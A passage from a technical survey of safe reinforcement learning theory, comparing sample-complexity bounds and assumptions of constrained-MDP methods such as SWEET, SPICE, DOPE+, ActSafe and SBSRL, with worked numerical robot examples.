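leaving out the powers of H. A margin of 0.1 contributes a factor of 10,000. The bound also grows with S⁴, compared with S² for SWEET. As with SWEET, the evidence consists of proofs, without experiments.

Li and colleagues also reduce what the agent must know at the start. If it has a safe policy but does not know that policy's cost, it first runs only this policy until the estimated margin is at least three times the possible error in the estimate. With one constraint, a margin of 0.1, a million episodes in total and a 5% chance of failure, this estimation phase takes at most about 14,600 episodes, all of them within the limit.

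If the agent has no safe policy, it has to find one during the estimation phase, and it may violate constraints until it does. One algorithm puts more weight on the constraints that recent policies have broken by the most or come closest to breaking, and another looks for policies that lower the weighted cost. Once the observed costs are far enough below the limits in total, the agent stops searching. Its safe policy is then to pick at random from all the policies it has tried. From then on, with high probability, every policy it runs is within the limits.

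Li and colleagues call the total violation constant because it does not grow with the number of later episodes, but it can still be large. For the toy problem with 10 states, four actions, five steps and a best possible margin of 0.2, the formula gives an estimation phase of about 250,000 episodes, before constants and logarithmic factors. Any of those episodes may use a policy that exceeds the limit.

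## What does a constraint cost when the reward is known?

SWEET is designed to handle every possible reward while keeping to a cost limit, so its bound combines the samples needed for both. When the reward is known, theorists can study the effect of the cost limit on its own, and some of their upper bounds have matching lower bounds.

Learning a final policy that does not exceed the limit at all (strict feasibility) can take 25 or more times as much data as learning one that may exceed it by up to ε (relaxed feasibility).

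### Learning from a simulator

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) assumes that the agent has a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state and action the agent chooses. The agent therefore doesn't need to explore and can't do any harm while learning, so only the constraint on the final policy matters.

Their method samples every action in every state equally often and builds a model from the results. It then sets a penalty per unit of cost, subtracts the total penalty from the reward and solves the resulting problem without the constraint. If the solution's cost is above the limit, the method raises the penalty, and if it is below, the method lowers it. After many rounds, the final policy is a random choice among all the solutions.

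For relaxed feasibility, the method loosens the limit slightly, so that the best safe policy still qualifies when the model overestimates its cost. With total reward and cost scaled to at most 1, it needs about

SA/((1 − γ)ε²)

samples, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the episode length H. An agent without a constraint needs just as many.

For strict feasibility, the method has to tighten the limit instead, and the number of samples rises to

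SA/((1 − γ)ζ²ε²).

Here ζ is the safety margin, which Huang and colleagues call Δ. Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

### Why a small margin makes errors expensive

Vaswani and colleagues explain the factor 1/ζ² with a choice between two actions. Suppose a warehouse robot may get stuck in at most 30% of episodes and has two routes. The fast route earns 1 but gets the robot stuck in 50% of episodes, while the careful route earns nothing and gets it stuck in 10%. The best safe policy takes each route half the time and earns 0.5 on average. The margin is 0.20, the difference between the 30% limit and the careful route's 10%.

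Now suppose the robot overestimates the cost of the careful route as 0.12. To keep its estimated cost within the limit, it has to take that route in 52.6% of episodes, which loses 0.026 of reward. If the two routes had costs of 0.32 and 0.28, the margin would be only 0.02. The same error would then raise the careful route's estimated cost to 0.30, so the robot could never take the fast route and would lose the entire 0.5.

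For small errors, the loss is about the error divided by 4ζ, so keeping the same loss with half the margin requires estimates that are twice as accurate, which takes four times the data. Under relaxed feasibility with a tolerance of 0.02, the robot could have kept taking each route half the time, because that policy's estimated cost is only 0.31 in both cases.

This example shows that one way of using the estimates requires many samples. To prove that every algorithm faces the same difficulty, Vaswani and colleagues built a family of problems with about SA jobs that earn almost the same reward. Each job has a cost slightly above the limit, so the agent has to alternate between doing a job and taking a safe option that earns nothing.

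Suppose each job's cost exceeds the limit by 0.02 and the safe option's cost is 0.02 below it. The agent can then work in half of its episodes. If one job exceeds the limit by only 0.018, the agent can do that job in 0.02/0.038 = 52.6% of episodes. Lowering the cost by 0.002 therefore raises the reward by 0.026, which is 13 times as much. The agent has to measure all the jobs' costs precisely enough to find the one with the slightly lower cost, whereas without the constraint it could pick any job and lose almost nothing.

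The same factor appears in tasks that never end, such as running a warehouse around the clock, where reward and cost are averaged per step. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found that strict feasibility multiplies the data needed by 1/ζ² and relaxed feasibility does not. They proved two lower bounds with this factor, one for any algorithm and one only for algorithms that sample every action equally often.

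Meeting several limits at once may take more data. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the simulator method to d limits. Its bound grows with d under relaxed feasibility and with d³ under strict feasibility, so going from one limit to three multiplies the bound by 3 or 27, respectively. Part of this increase comes from the proof, which has to cover every combination of Lagrange multipliers on a grid. These are upper bounds, and a better method might need less data.

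### Learning by interaction

A real robot can't ask to see what happens in any state it likes, because it has to get there first. Liu, Li and Yang showed that this doesn't change the rates. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, their method needs about

SAH³/ε²

episodes under relaxed feasibility, which matches the lower bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues for learning without a constraint. Under strict feasibility, it needs about

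SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

The higher power of H comes from the scale of the rewards and costs, which allows the margin ζ to be almost as large as H. If total reward and total cost are instead at most 1 per episode, the two bounds become HSA/ε² and HSA/(ε²ζ²). Strict feasibility therefore multiplies the number of episodes by 1/ζ², or 25 when the margin is 0.2.

The factor comes from how far the method shifts the limit. On this scale, the method loosens the limit by ε/2 for relaxed feasibility and tightens it by εζ/2 for strict feasibility. With ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.2, a limit of 0.30 becomes 0.35 in the relaxed case and 0.29 in the strict case. Estimation errors have to fit within the shift, so they can be about 0.05 in the relaxed case but only about 0.01 in the strict case. Reducing the errors to one fifth of their size takes 25 times as much data.

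Liu, Li and Yang argue that the strict bound is also the best possible. A simulator can generate whole episodes for any algorithm that learns by interaction, so an algorithm of this kind that needed less data than the simulator lower bound would contradict that bound. They convert the lower bound from discounted rewards to episodes in a single line, without a separate proof, so its power of H is less certain than the factor 1/ζ².

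Strict feasibility here applies only to the final policy. During learning, the method treats rarely tried actions as having a higher reward and a lower cost than it has measured. This draws the agent to actions that may be dangerous, whereas SWEET makes pessimistic assumptions about them.

The violations during learning are limited, but only as a net total in which cheap episodes offset expensive ones. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the error from solving for prices approximately, the net excess over K episodes is at most

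√(HSAK) − Kεζ/2.

For a toy problem with 10 states, four actions, five steps, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.2, the total excess allowed by the bound reaches its maximum of 5,000 after 500,000 episodes. A robot allowed to get stuck in 30% of episodes could get stuck 150,000 times in that period and still meet its limit on average. Under the bound, it could get stuck about 155,000 times. The increase is small, but the bound still allows individual policies to be far above the limit.

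Some of those policies may also be part of the final policy, which picks at random from all the policies the agent ran. Averaged over this choice, its expected cost is within the limit, but in a particular episode the robot may be following an early policy whose expected cost is well over it.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* notes that earlier methods based on Lagrange multipliers guaranteed only that the average policy was safe, so they could be unsafe in half of all episodes. With the paper's algorithm, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero, but the algorithm can't guarantee that every episode stays within the limit.

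### Keeping to the limit in every episode

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) achieves this stricter guarantee with a method called OptPess-LP. The method starts from a baseline policy with a known expected cost and a margin κ. With high probability, every policy it runs stays within the limit.

OptPess-LP permits policies in much the same way as SWEET. Among the permitted policies, it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, while SWEET picks the most uncertain one. OptPess-LP can find its policy with a linear program, so it avoids the hard search that SWEET requires.

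Pessimism about cost slows the agent down. The best safe policy may fail the safety check, as in SWEET's planning phase, and a mix of policies that passes earns less reward. OptPess-LP keeps its reward estimates optimistic despite this by multiplying the bonuses for rarely tried actions by 1 + 4/κ, where total cost is scaled to at most 1. For κ = 0.1, the bonuses become 41 times as large, so the agent takes much longer to give up on poor actions.

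Liu, Zhou and colleagues measure the loss as regret, which here means the total reward the agent misses over K episodes compared with the best safe policy. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the regret is at most about

(H³/κ) · √(S³AK),

plus a term that doesn't grow with K. The average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K. Once it is below ε, the agent can stop and pick one of its past policies at random. All of them respect the limit, so the final policy is strictly feasible too.

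Bura and colleagues later removed a factor of √S from the regret bound with a method called DOPE (2022). *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) then removed a factor of √H with DOPE+, which adds less pessimism to its estimates.

DOPE multiplies the uncertainty about each transition by 2H, as if a wrong prediction could affect the full reward or cost of an episode at every step. Large swings can't happen at every step, so Yu and colleagues replaced 2H with 8√H plus terms that matter less as data accumulates. This lowers the multiplier from 200 to 80 for episodes of 100 steps, but only from 40 to about 36 for 20 steps, and below 16 steps the new multiplier is larger.

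*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) converts these regret bounds into sample complexities. The table rescales these figures so that total reward and cost are at most 1, and adds the bounds of Liu, Li and Yang. The last column gives the number of episodes relative to learning without a constraint, for 1,000 states, 20 steps and margins κ and ζ of 0.2.

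| What must respect the limit | Method | Episodes | Relative number |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Final policy, within ε | Liu, Li and Yang | HSA/ε² | 1 |
| Final policy, strictly | Liu, Li and Yang | HSA/(ζ²ε²) | 25 |
| Every policy | OptPess-LP | H²S³A/(κ²ε²) | 500,000,000 |
| Every policy | DOPE | H²S²A/(κ²ε²) | 500,000 |
| Every policy | DOPE+ | HS²A/(κ²ε²) | 25,000 |

The bounds for safe learning fell by a factor of 20,000 in three years for the same problem, so the remaining gap may well shrink too. Ni and Kamgarpour also list a method that doesn't learn a model. Its bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε requires 64 times as much data.

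Yu and colleagues compare DOPE+ with the lower bound for learning without a constraint, which doesn't depend on the margin. The lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues seems to allow a stronger comparison. It should apply to any method that never exceeds the limit, because such a method can return a strictly feasible policy. Starting with a safe baseline doesn't weaken this bound, because all the problems used to prove it share the same safe option, which the agent could already know.

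If this is right, learning takes at least HSA/(ζ²ε²) episodes, and DOPE+ needs at most S · (ζ/κ)² times as many when ε is small. When the baseline is also the safest policy, κ equals ζ and only the factor S remains. Many of the extra episodes that seem to be needed for staying safe during learning would then be needed just to make the final policy strictly feasible.

A baseline close to the limit makes κ much smaller than ζ. Zuo and Stradi reduce this disadvantage by first searching for a better baseline. Their agent safely tests other policies by mixing them with the original baseline, and stops when it has a baseline with at least half the largest possible margin. Suppose a robot's cost limit is 0.30, its baseline has a cost of 0.28 and the safest policy has a cost of 0.10. The search would raise the margin from 0.02 to at least 0.10 and lower the factor 1/κ² from 2,500 to at most 100.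 The search takes additional episodes, but it doesn't require a nearly optimal policy.

If the agent starts without a known safe policy, Liu, Zhou and colleagues can only bound the violations. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs to know that a policy with a certain margin exists, but not which one it is. It starts with a tightened limit and relaxes it as data comes in. The net total of violations stays below a fixed bound, however long the agent learns. For the toy problem with a margin of 0.2, that bound is around 3 million before constants and logarithmic factors, on a scale where the cost of one episode is at most 1.

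### Using experience from related tasks

Ni and Kamgarpour's method needs less real-world data because it first trains on related tasks in a simulator. For example, a robot might practise on floors with many levels of friction, then work on a floor whose friction it doesn't know. The method may violate constraints in the simulator, but every policy it runs in the real world must satisfy them.

In the simulator, the method collects a set of tasks that includes a close match for almost any new task. It finds a nearly optimal policy for each task and one policy that is safe for all of them. In the real world, it starts with the safe policy and then mixes in the candidate with the highest predicted reward, at first with a small probability. If the observed reward or cost differs too much from the prediction, the method drops the candidate and tries the next. Otherwise it gradually raises the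 candidate's share.

With C as the number of tasks needed to cover the possibilities, the required number of real-world samples, again scaled to a total of at most 1, is about

C/((1 − γ)ξ²ε²),

where ξ is the margin of the shared safe policy. C takes the place of SA, which saves a lot of data if the tasks are similar. If they vary in many ways, C can be so large that the training gives little benefit.

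Ni and Kamgarpour proved a matching lower bound. It holds even for an agent that has a simulator of the new task and only has to end with a strictly feasible, nearly optimal policy. Their method also stays safe while it learns, yet it matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. In this setting, safe exploration therefore takes almost no more data than finding a strictly feasible final policy.

However, the agent has unusually good information because it starts with a policy that is safe for every task and a list of candidates with predicted costs. The theorem also requires the new task to be very close to a training task. With γ = 0.9, the permitted difference is about 1/1,500 of the safety margin.

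The method was less demanding in practice. Ni and Kamgarpour tested it on a 7-by-7 grid where the agent sometimes moved at random. The best route was a shortcut between unsafe cells when there was little randomness, and a longer path around the edge when there was more. Over ten test tasks, the method had about half the regret of the best alternative, and all the methods, including DOPE+, satisfied the constraint. The comparison included no unconstrained agent, so it doesn't show how much extra data safety required.

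### How much of SWEET's extra cost is unavoidable?

With margins of 0.2, safe exploration and a strictly feasible final policy each multiply SWEET's bound by 25. The lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues suggests that the factor for the final policy is unavoidable, because that factor applies even when the reward is known and the agent has a simulator.

This inference has a gap. The lower bound for a known reward is HSA/(ζ²ε²), while exploring for every reward without any constraint already takes HS²A/ε² episodes. With 1,000 states and a margin ζ of 0.2, the second is 40 times the first. Showing that SWEET needs both the S² and the 1/ζ² would require a proof that the factors multiply. They probably do, since the agent has to estimate costs more precisely when the margin is small, and in SWEET's setting the cost function for planning can also be new.

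None of these papers proves a matching lower bound for the factor due to safe exploration. Xiong and colleagues come closest, but their agent has no baseline and its violations are counted at every step. They describe problems where an unconstrained agent can keep its regret over T steps near T^((1−α)/2), for some α between 0 and 1. On at least one of these problems, an agent whose violations grow no faster than T^(1−α) must have regret of at least about √T. With α = 0.5 and a million steps, the constrained agent's regret is at least about 1,000, compared with about 32 for the unconstrained agent, ignoring other factors. Safety can therefore slow learning considerably, but this result doesn't include a safety margin, so it can't be compared directly with SWEET's bound.

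A simple example gives a partial lower bound for SWEET's setting. Suppose everything the agent needs to learn about lies behind a door. Opening the door has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and the exploration limit is 0.2. The safety margin is then also 0.2, and no permitted policy opens the door in more than 20% of episodes. If planning has no cost limit, a later reward may lie behind the door, so the agent needs as much data from there as an unconstrained agent would. Collecting that data takes at least five times as many episodes.

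In such cases, safe exploration needs at least 1/Δ times as much data, while SWEET's upper bound is a factor of 1/Δ². The unavoidable factor is therefore between 5 and 25 for a margin of 0.2, and between 20 and 400 for a margin of 0.05. The example doesn't work if the same limit also applies to the final policy, because that policy could rarely open the door either, so mistakes about what lies behind it would matter less.

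## What must each approach know in advance, and can the two be combined?

SWEET can keep every exploration policy within its safety limit because it starts from a policy that engineers already trust. SPICE starts without one and leaves the agent unprotected in the first round. Every method must either assume some prior knowledge or accept some early risk, because without prior knowledge there is no way to tell whether the agent's first action is safe.

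### Two identical buttons

Suppose a robot has to press one of two buttons that look identical. One does nothing, and the other starts a fire. In one world the dangerous button is on the left, and in another it is on the right. Before its first press, the robot has seen the same things in both worlds, so it presses the left button with the same probability p in both. Its chance of starting a fire is p in one world and 1 − p in the other, and at least one of these is 50% or more. With ten buttons of which only one is safe, every algorithm has at least a 90% chance of starting a fire in at least one of the ten worlds.

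This argument applies to both meanings of a violation. In at least one world, the robot is likely to enter an unsafe state, and if a fire is assigned a cost of 1, the robot's first policy has an expected cost of at least 0.5, far above a limit such as 0.05.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In the paper's version, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so the agent can't use what it learns from a mistake.

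The information that a safe button exists doesn't help the robot in this example. For the same reason, the algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues that assumes only that a safe policy exists can limit the total violation but cannot prevent it.

Plaut and colleagues group the ways around the problem by their assumptions. Some methods assume that the agent can recover from any error, as SPICE does in its first round. Others, including SWEET, give the agent prior knowledge. Plaut and colleagues' own method lets the agent ask a human mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They proved that the share of steps on which the agent asks and its average loss compared with the mentor both approach zero over time. The method requires a mentor who is available whenever the agent asks.

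### Why a safe option is not enough

If the robot had a third button that it knew was harmless, it could stay safe forever by pressing only that one, but it would learn nothing about the other two. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can always do nothing, for a reward of 0. If it acts, it can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is good in one familiar situation and that similar situations give similar rewards.

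Liaw and Plaut proved that this is too little if every situation the agent meets is very unfamiliar. Suppose it faces 1,000 such situations, and acting earns either 1 every time or −99 every time. An agent that never acts misses a reward of 1,000 in the good case. An agent that acts even once loses 99 in the bad case. If the two cases are equally likely, any agent loses at least 49.5 on average. In the theorem, a longer series of situations is also more unfamiliar, so a single wrong action can lose more reward, and the minimum loss grows in proportion to the number of situations. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) similarly shows that if no action known to be safe can reveal whether any other action is safe, the agent has to keep to the known ones and misses some reward in every round.

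The agent also needs a way to learn about untried actions from safe ones. SPICE uses its model, which assumes that what the agent learned about a car at speed 0.3 also holds at 0.9, and SWEET uses its margin. Liaw and Plaut note that methods with a safe fallback usually assume that a violation has a bounded cost and that the fallback stays below the limit by a known amount. Under those assumptions, an agent can take a risk with a small, known probability, but if a single fire could have unbounded cost, no probability above zero would be small enough.

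### What SPICE and SWEET rely on

SPICE needs a description of the unsafe states using variables the agent can measure. "Speed above 1" is enough for the car, but nobody could write such inequalities for the pixels of a camera image. SPICE also needs a simple backup controller for when the shield finds no safe plan.

SWEET needs a baseline policy that stays below the limit by a known margin κ, and it needs the cost of every action in every state. It also needs a lower bound on the safety margins to decide when to stop exploring. Huang and colleagues note that rule-based driving systems and expert-guided settings for mobile phone networks could serve as baselines. They also suggest imitating an expert, or training a policy to reduce its cost below the limit. That training could exceed the limit, so it would have to be done in a simulator.

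The margin may be harder to obtain than the policy. Suppose a warehouse robot is allowed to get stuck in at most 20% of runs, and it got stuck in 10 of 100 tests. The measured margin is 0.10, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 17.6%, so engineers could safely claim a margin of only 0.024. If the robot had got stuck in 100 of 1,000 tests, they could claim about 0.08.

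Both methods also assume that the environment returns to a starting state after each episode, which would not happen if, for example, a delivery robot fell into a river. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes such resets as a strong assumption of earlier methods that avoid violations without outside help.

| | SPICE | SWEET |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Avoid unsafe states | Keep each policy's expected cost within a limit |
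| State space | Continuous, with few variables | Finite or low-rank |
| Prior knowledge | Unsafe states, backup controller | Baseline policy, its margin, cost function, lower bound on safety margins; candidate models in the low-rank version |
| Guarantee | Safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ_M)ⁱ, up to the safety horizon | With high probability, every exploration policy is within the limit, and the final policy is strictly feasible and nearly optimal for any reward |
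| What can break it | Inaccurate model, no safe plan; first round not covered | Wrong baseline margin, true model missing from the candidates; error in the concavity proof affects the final policy |
| Computation | A few quadratic programs per action | Search over all permitted policies, with no practical method given |
| Evidence | Theorems and ten simulated tasks | Theorems only |

SPICE is best suited to machines that have few state variables, face an easily described danger and do little damage when they fail early on. A small wheeled robot with padded bumpers is one example. SWEET's assumptions fit a service that already works and whose goals keep changing. The operator of a phone network, for example, may have safe settings, tolerate an occasional overload and want to try many objectives. But SWEET would first need a practical search method.

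SWEET and SPICE can't be ranked on a common scale. In the earlier example of 1,000 training episodes with at most a 5% chance of a crash in each, an agent using SWEET could crash about 50 times and stay within its limit throughout. An agent using SPICE might crash only six times, all in the first ten episodes, but its first policy would probably have broken SWEET's constraint. Their outputs also differ, since SPICE learns a policy for one reward and SWEET collects data for every possible reward.

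Engineers with a baseline policy could use it in SPICE's first round instead of a random policy. If the baseline fails in 10% of episodes, ten unshielded episodes would cause one failure on average. But the model would have data only from states the baseline visits, so the shield could be wrong about other states. The agent would still need a safe way to collect data elsewhere, which SWEET's search for uncertain policies provides.

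### Safe exploration of continuous environments

*ActSafe* (ICLR 2025) combines a learned model of continuous dynamics, as in SPICE, with exploration like SWEET's. Its constraint is also on expected cost per episode, and it does not check individual actions.

The agent learns a model that gives an error range with each prediction. It treats a policy as safe only if the policy's cost is within the limit under every model that fits these ranges. Among the safe policies, it runs the one likely to collect the most data where the model is uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring for its own sake and pursues the reward.

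The proof assumes that the agent knows the reward and cost functions and at least one safe policy. It also assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, that costs and dynamics change gradually from one state to the next, and that the dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions. If these assumptions hold, then with high probability every policy the agent runs is within the limit.

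The agent does not need to know a margin, but the margin affects what it can achieve. In the theory, the agent adds a policy to its safe set if it is similar enough to one already there. Suppose the limit is 0.20 and the accuracy ε is 0.02. From a policy with a cost of 0.10, the agent can reach others whose cost might be up to 0.08 higher. From a policy with a cost of 0.19, it may be unable to reach any. The theorem guarantees that the final policy is within ε of the best reachable safe policy, which may be much worse than the best safe policy overall. SWEET's target is the best safe policy overall, because its proof can mix any forbidden policy with the baseline.

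For episodes of H steps and K rounds of expanding the safe set, the number of exploration episodes n is enough once

n/(γₙβₙ⁴) ≥ C(K + 1)H⁶/ε².

Here γₙ measures how much information the data can provide about the dynamics, βₙ sets the width of the error ranges, and C depends on the noise, the number of state variables and the largest possible reward and cost. Since γₙ and βₙ usually grow with n, the number of episodes grows somewhat faster than 1/ε². Doubling the episode length multiplies the right-hand side by 64.

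In tests on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, ActSafe used Gaussian processes for its model. The agent explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost, then used the model to plan a swing-up. A version that relied on the model's average prediction was unsafe during exploration, as was an earlier exploration method without a safety constraint. However, ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

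The exact safe set is too hard to compute for larger problems, so the team replaced it with an approximation based on several neural networks. They tested this version on simulated robots that see through a camera. It exceeded the cost limit much less than the other methods did, but earned slightly less reward than the strongest of them. On three tasks that gave a reward only for success, it did much better than an agent that pursued the reward from the start.

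Before these camera tests, the agent collected data for 200,000 steps without having to respect the limit. This was less than 5% of all the data, but on a real robot it would mean 200 unprotected episodes of 1,000 steps each. The practical version therefore has the same weakness as SPICE's first round.

Other recent methods divide the work differently:

- *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) also explores first and pursues reward later. The agent measures how safe different states are until the largest uncertainty among the states it knows to be safe is small enough.
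- *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) lets the agent start an episode with a new policy and switch to a known safe one before the accumulated uncertainty becomes too large. This adds a shield-like intervention to a limit on expected cost.
- *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) alternates between finding the largest region where the agent can stay safe and improving the model with data from that region. The process converges to a point where neither can improve the other any further.

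### Testing a policy in many possible worlds

To guarantee that a policy is safe, ActSafe would have to find the worst of infinitely many plausible models. Vignola and colleagues replaced this search with a finite number of checks in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). Their method, SBSRL, draws a set of random models and permits a policy only if the policy's predicted cost is at least a small margin below the limit in every model.

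If the set is large enough, at least one model is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The agent doesn't have to know which one. For d state variables and episodes of H steps, a policy's cost in that model differs from its true cost by at most

ζ√d · H²c/σ,

where c is the largest cost per step and σ is the size of the random disturbances. SBSRL lowers the cost limit by this amount, so a policy that passes in every model is safe in reality. As data come in, the method adjusts the models to stay within the current error ranges.

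This proof can require a very large number of models. For four state variables, 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and disturbances of size 0.01, the formula gives 2,000,000 · ζ. If the initial safe policy has a margin of 10, one of the models must match the true dynamics to within 0.000005. The number of models also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If four variables require 66,000 models, eight require about 1.5 billion with everything else unchanged. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover those smaller sets.

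SBSRL needs more prior knowledge than ActSafe's theory does. Engineers must supply an initial model, a bound on its error, and enough information to identify a policy that stays below the limit by a margin under every model the bound allows. They could get the initial model from a simulator or recorded data.

SBSRL also has no separate exploration phase. In each episode, the agent picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are safe and would pass through enough uncertainty. If the best policy for the reward is informative enough, the agent simply runs it. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets the uncertainty requirement, much as SWEET stops when its most uncertain permitted policy is certain enough. The number of episodes is at most about

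Cγ³/ε²,

where γ again measures how much information the data can provide and C is a constant for the problem. The bound for ActSafe grows at the same rate, because β⁴ grows like γ². SBSRL's final policy is nearly as good as the best one that the agent can reach from its initial policies through a continuous series of safe changes.

In simulated pendulum and cartpole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. On the pendulum, it learned faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first. Vignola and colleagues also tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, with SBSRL making 60 decisions per second. The cost was the energy lost in collisions. Starting from recorded drives, SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed within the limit in all three runs. A version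 that checked only the average prediction had higher costs.

The car's model was a set of neural networks, so the proof for Gaussian processes does not apply to it. The result with the car is still stronger evidence for practical use than simulations alone. Vignola and colleagues name two remaining limitations: someone has to reset the car after each episode, and the constraint applies to expected cost instead of to every state.

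### Learning to be safe in a simulator first

If engineers have a simulator but no safe policy, they can train one there. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) trains a *guide* without a task reward. The guide learns to satisfy a safety constraint while moving around as much as possible. It is allowed to violate the constraint in the simulator, but not when it later helps a second agent, the *student*, learn a task in the real world.

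The student starts each episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of the episode as soon as the student incurs a cost. The student also earns extra reward for choosing actions the guide is likely to choose. The weight of this bonus falls as the student's policy becomes safe, so the student can eventually act alone.

Yang and colleagues proved that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real task if the available actions are the same, the real cost limit is at least as high, and the guide's view of the state includes everything that affects future costs. The task can be new. For example, a guide that observes only its own position and the positions of the obstacles can help a student that also has to find a goal.

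The proof covers the guide acting alone, but not an episode that the student starts and the guide finishes. Because the guide takes over only after the first cost, it also cannot prevent a crash that ends the episode. It is more useful when harm builds up over time, as when a robot stays in a hazardous area.

In tests on three simulated navigation tasks, the method kept the average cost within the limit throughout the student's training. Only one other method did this, and it had an expert already trained on the real task. CPO exceeded the limit early in training on every task and never became safe on the hardest one. Starting CPO from a policy trained in the simulator did not solve the problem, probably because the policy adapted poorly to the new reward.

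Two variants show why the student and the guide both have to collect data. When only the student collected data, it broke the limit early in training. When only the guide collected data, training was safe, but the student did not learn a good safe policy. A guide trained without the reward for moving around was also safe, but it explored a smaller area, and its student needed more data.

Such a guide could serve as the baseline policy that SWEET needs, or replace the random policy in SPICE's first round. Engineers could estimate the guide's margin by running it many times in the simulator, if the simulator reproduces the real costs.

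Yang and colleagues leave the guide's training data out of their comparisons, arguing that it becomes negligible if many students share a guide. If training a guide took two million simulated steps, for instance, that would add 20,000 steps per task for 100 tasks, but the full two million for a single task. A lone student might therefore need more data in total than an agent trained from scratch, although the extra steps would be in a simulator, where violations do no damage.
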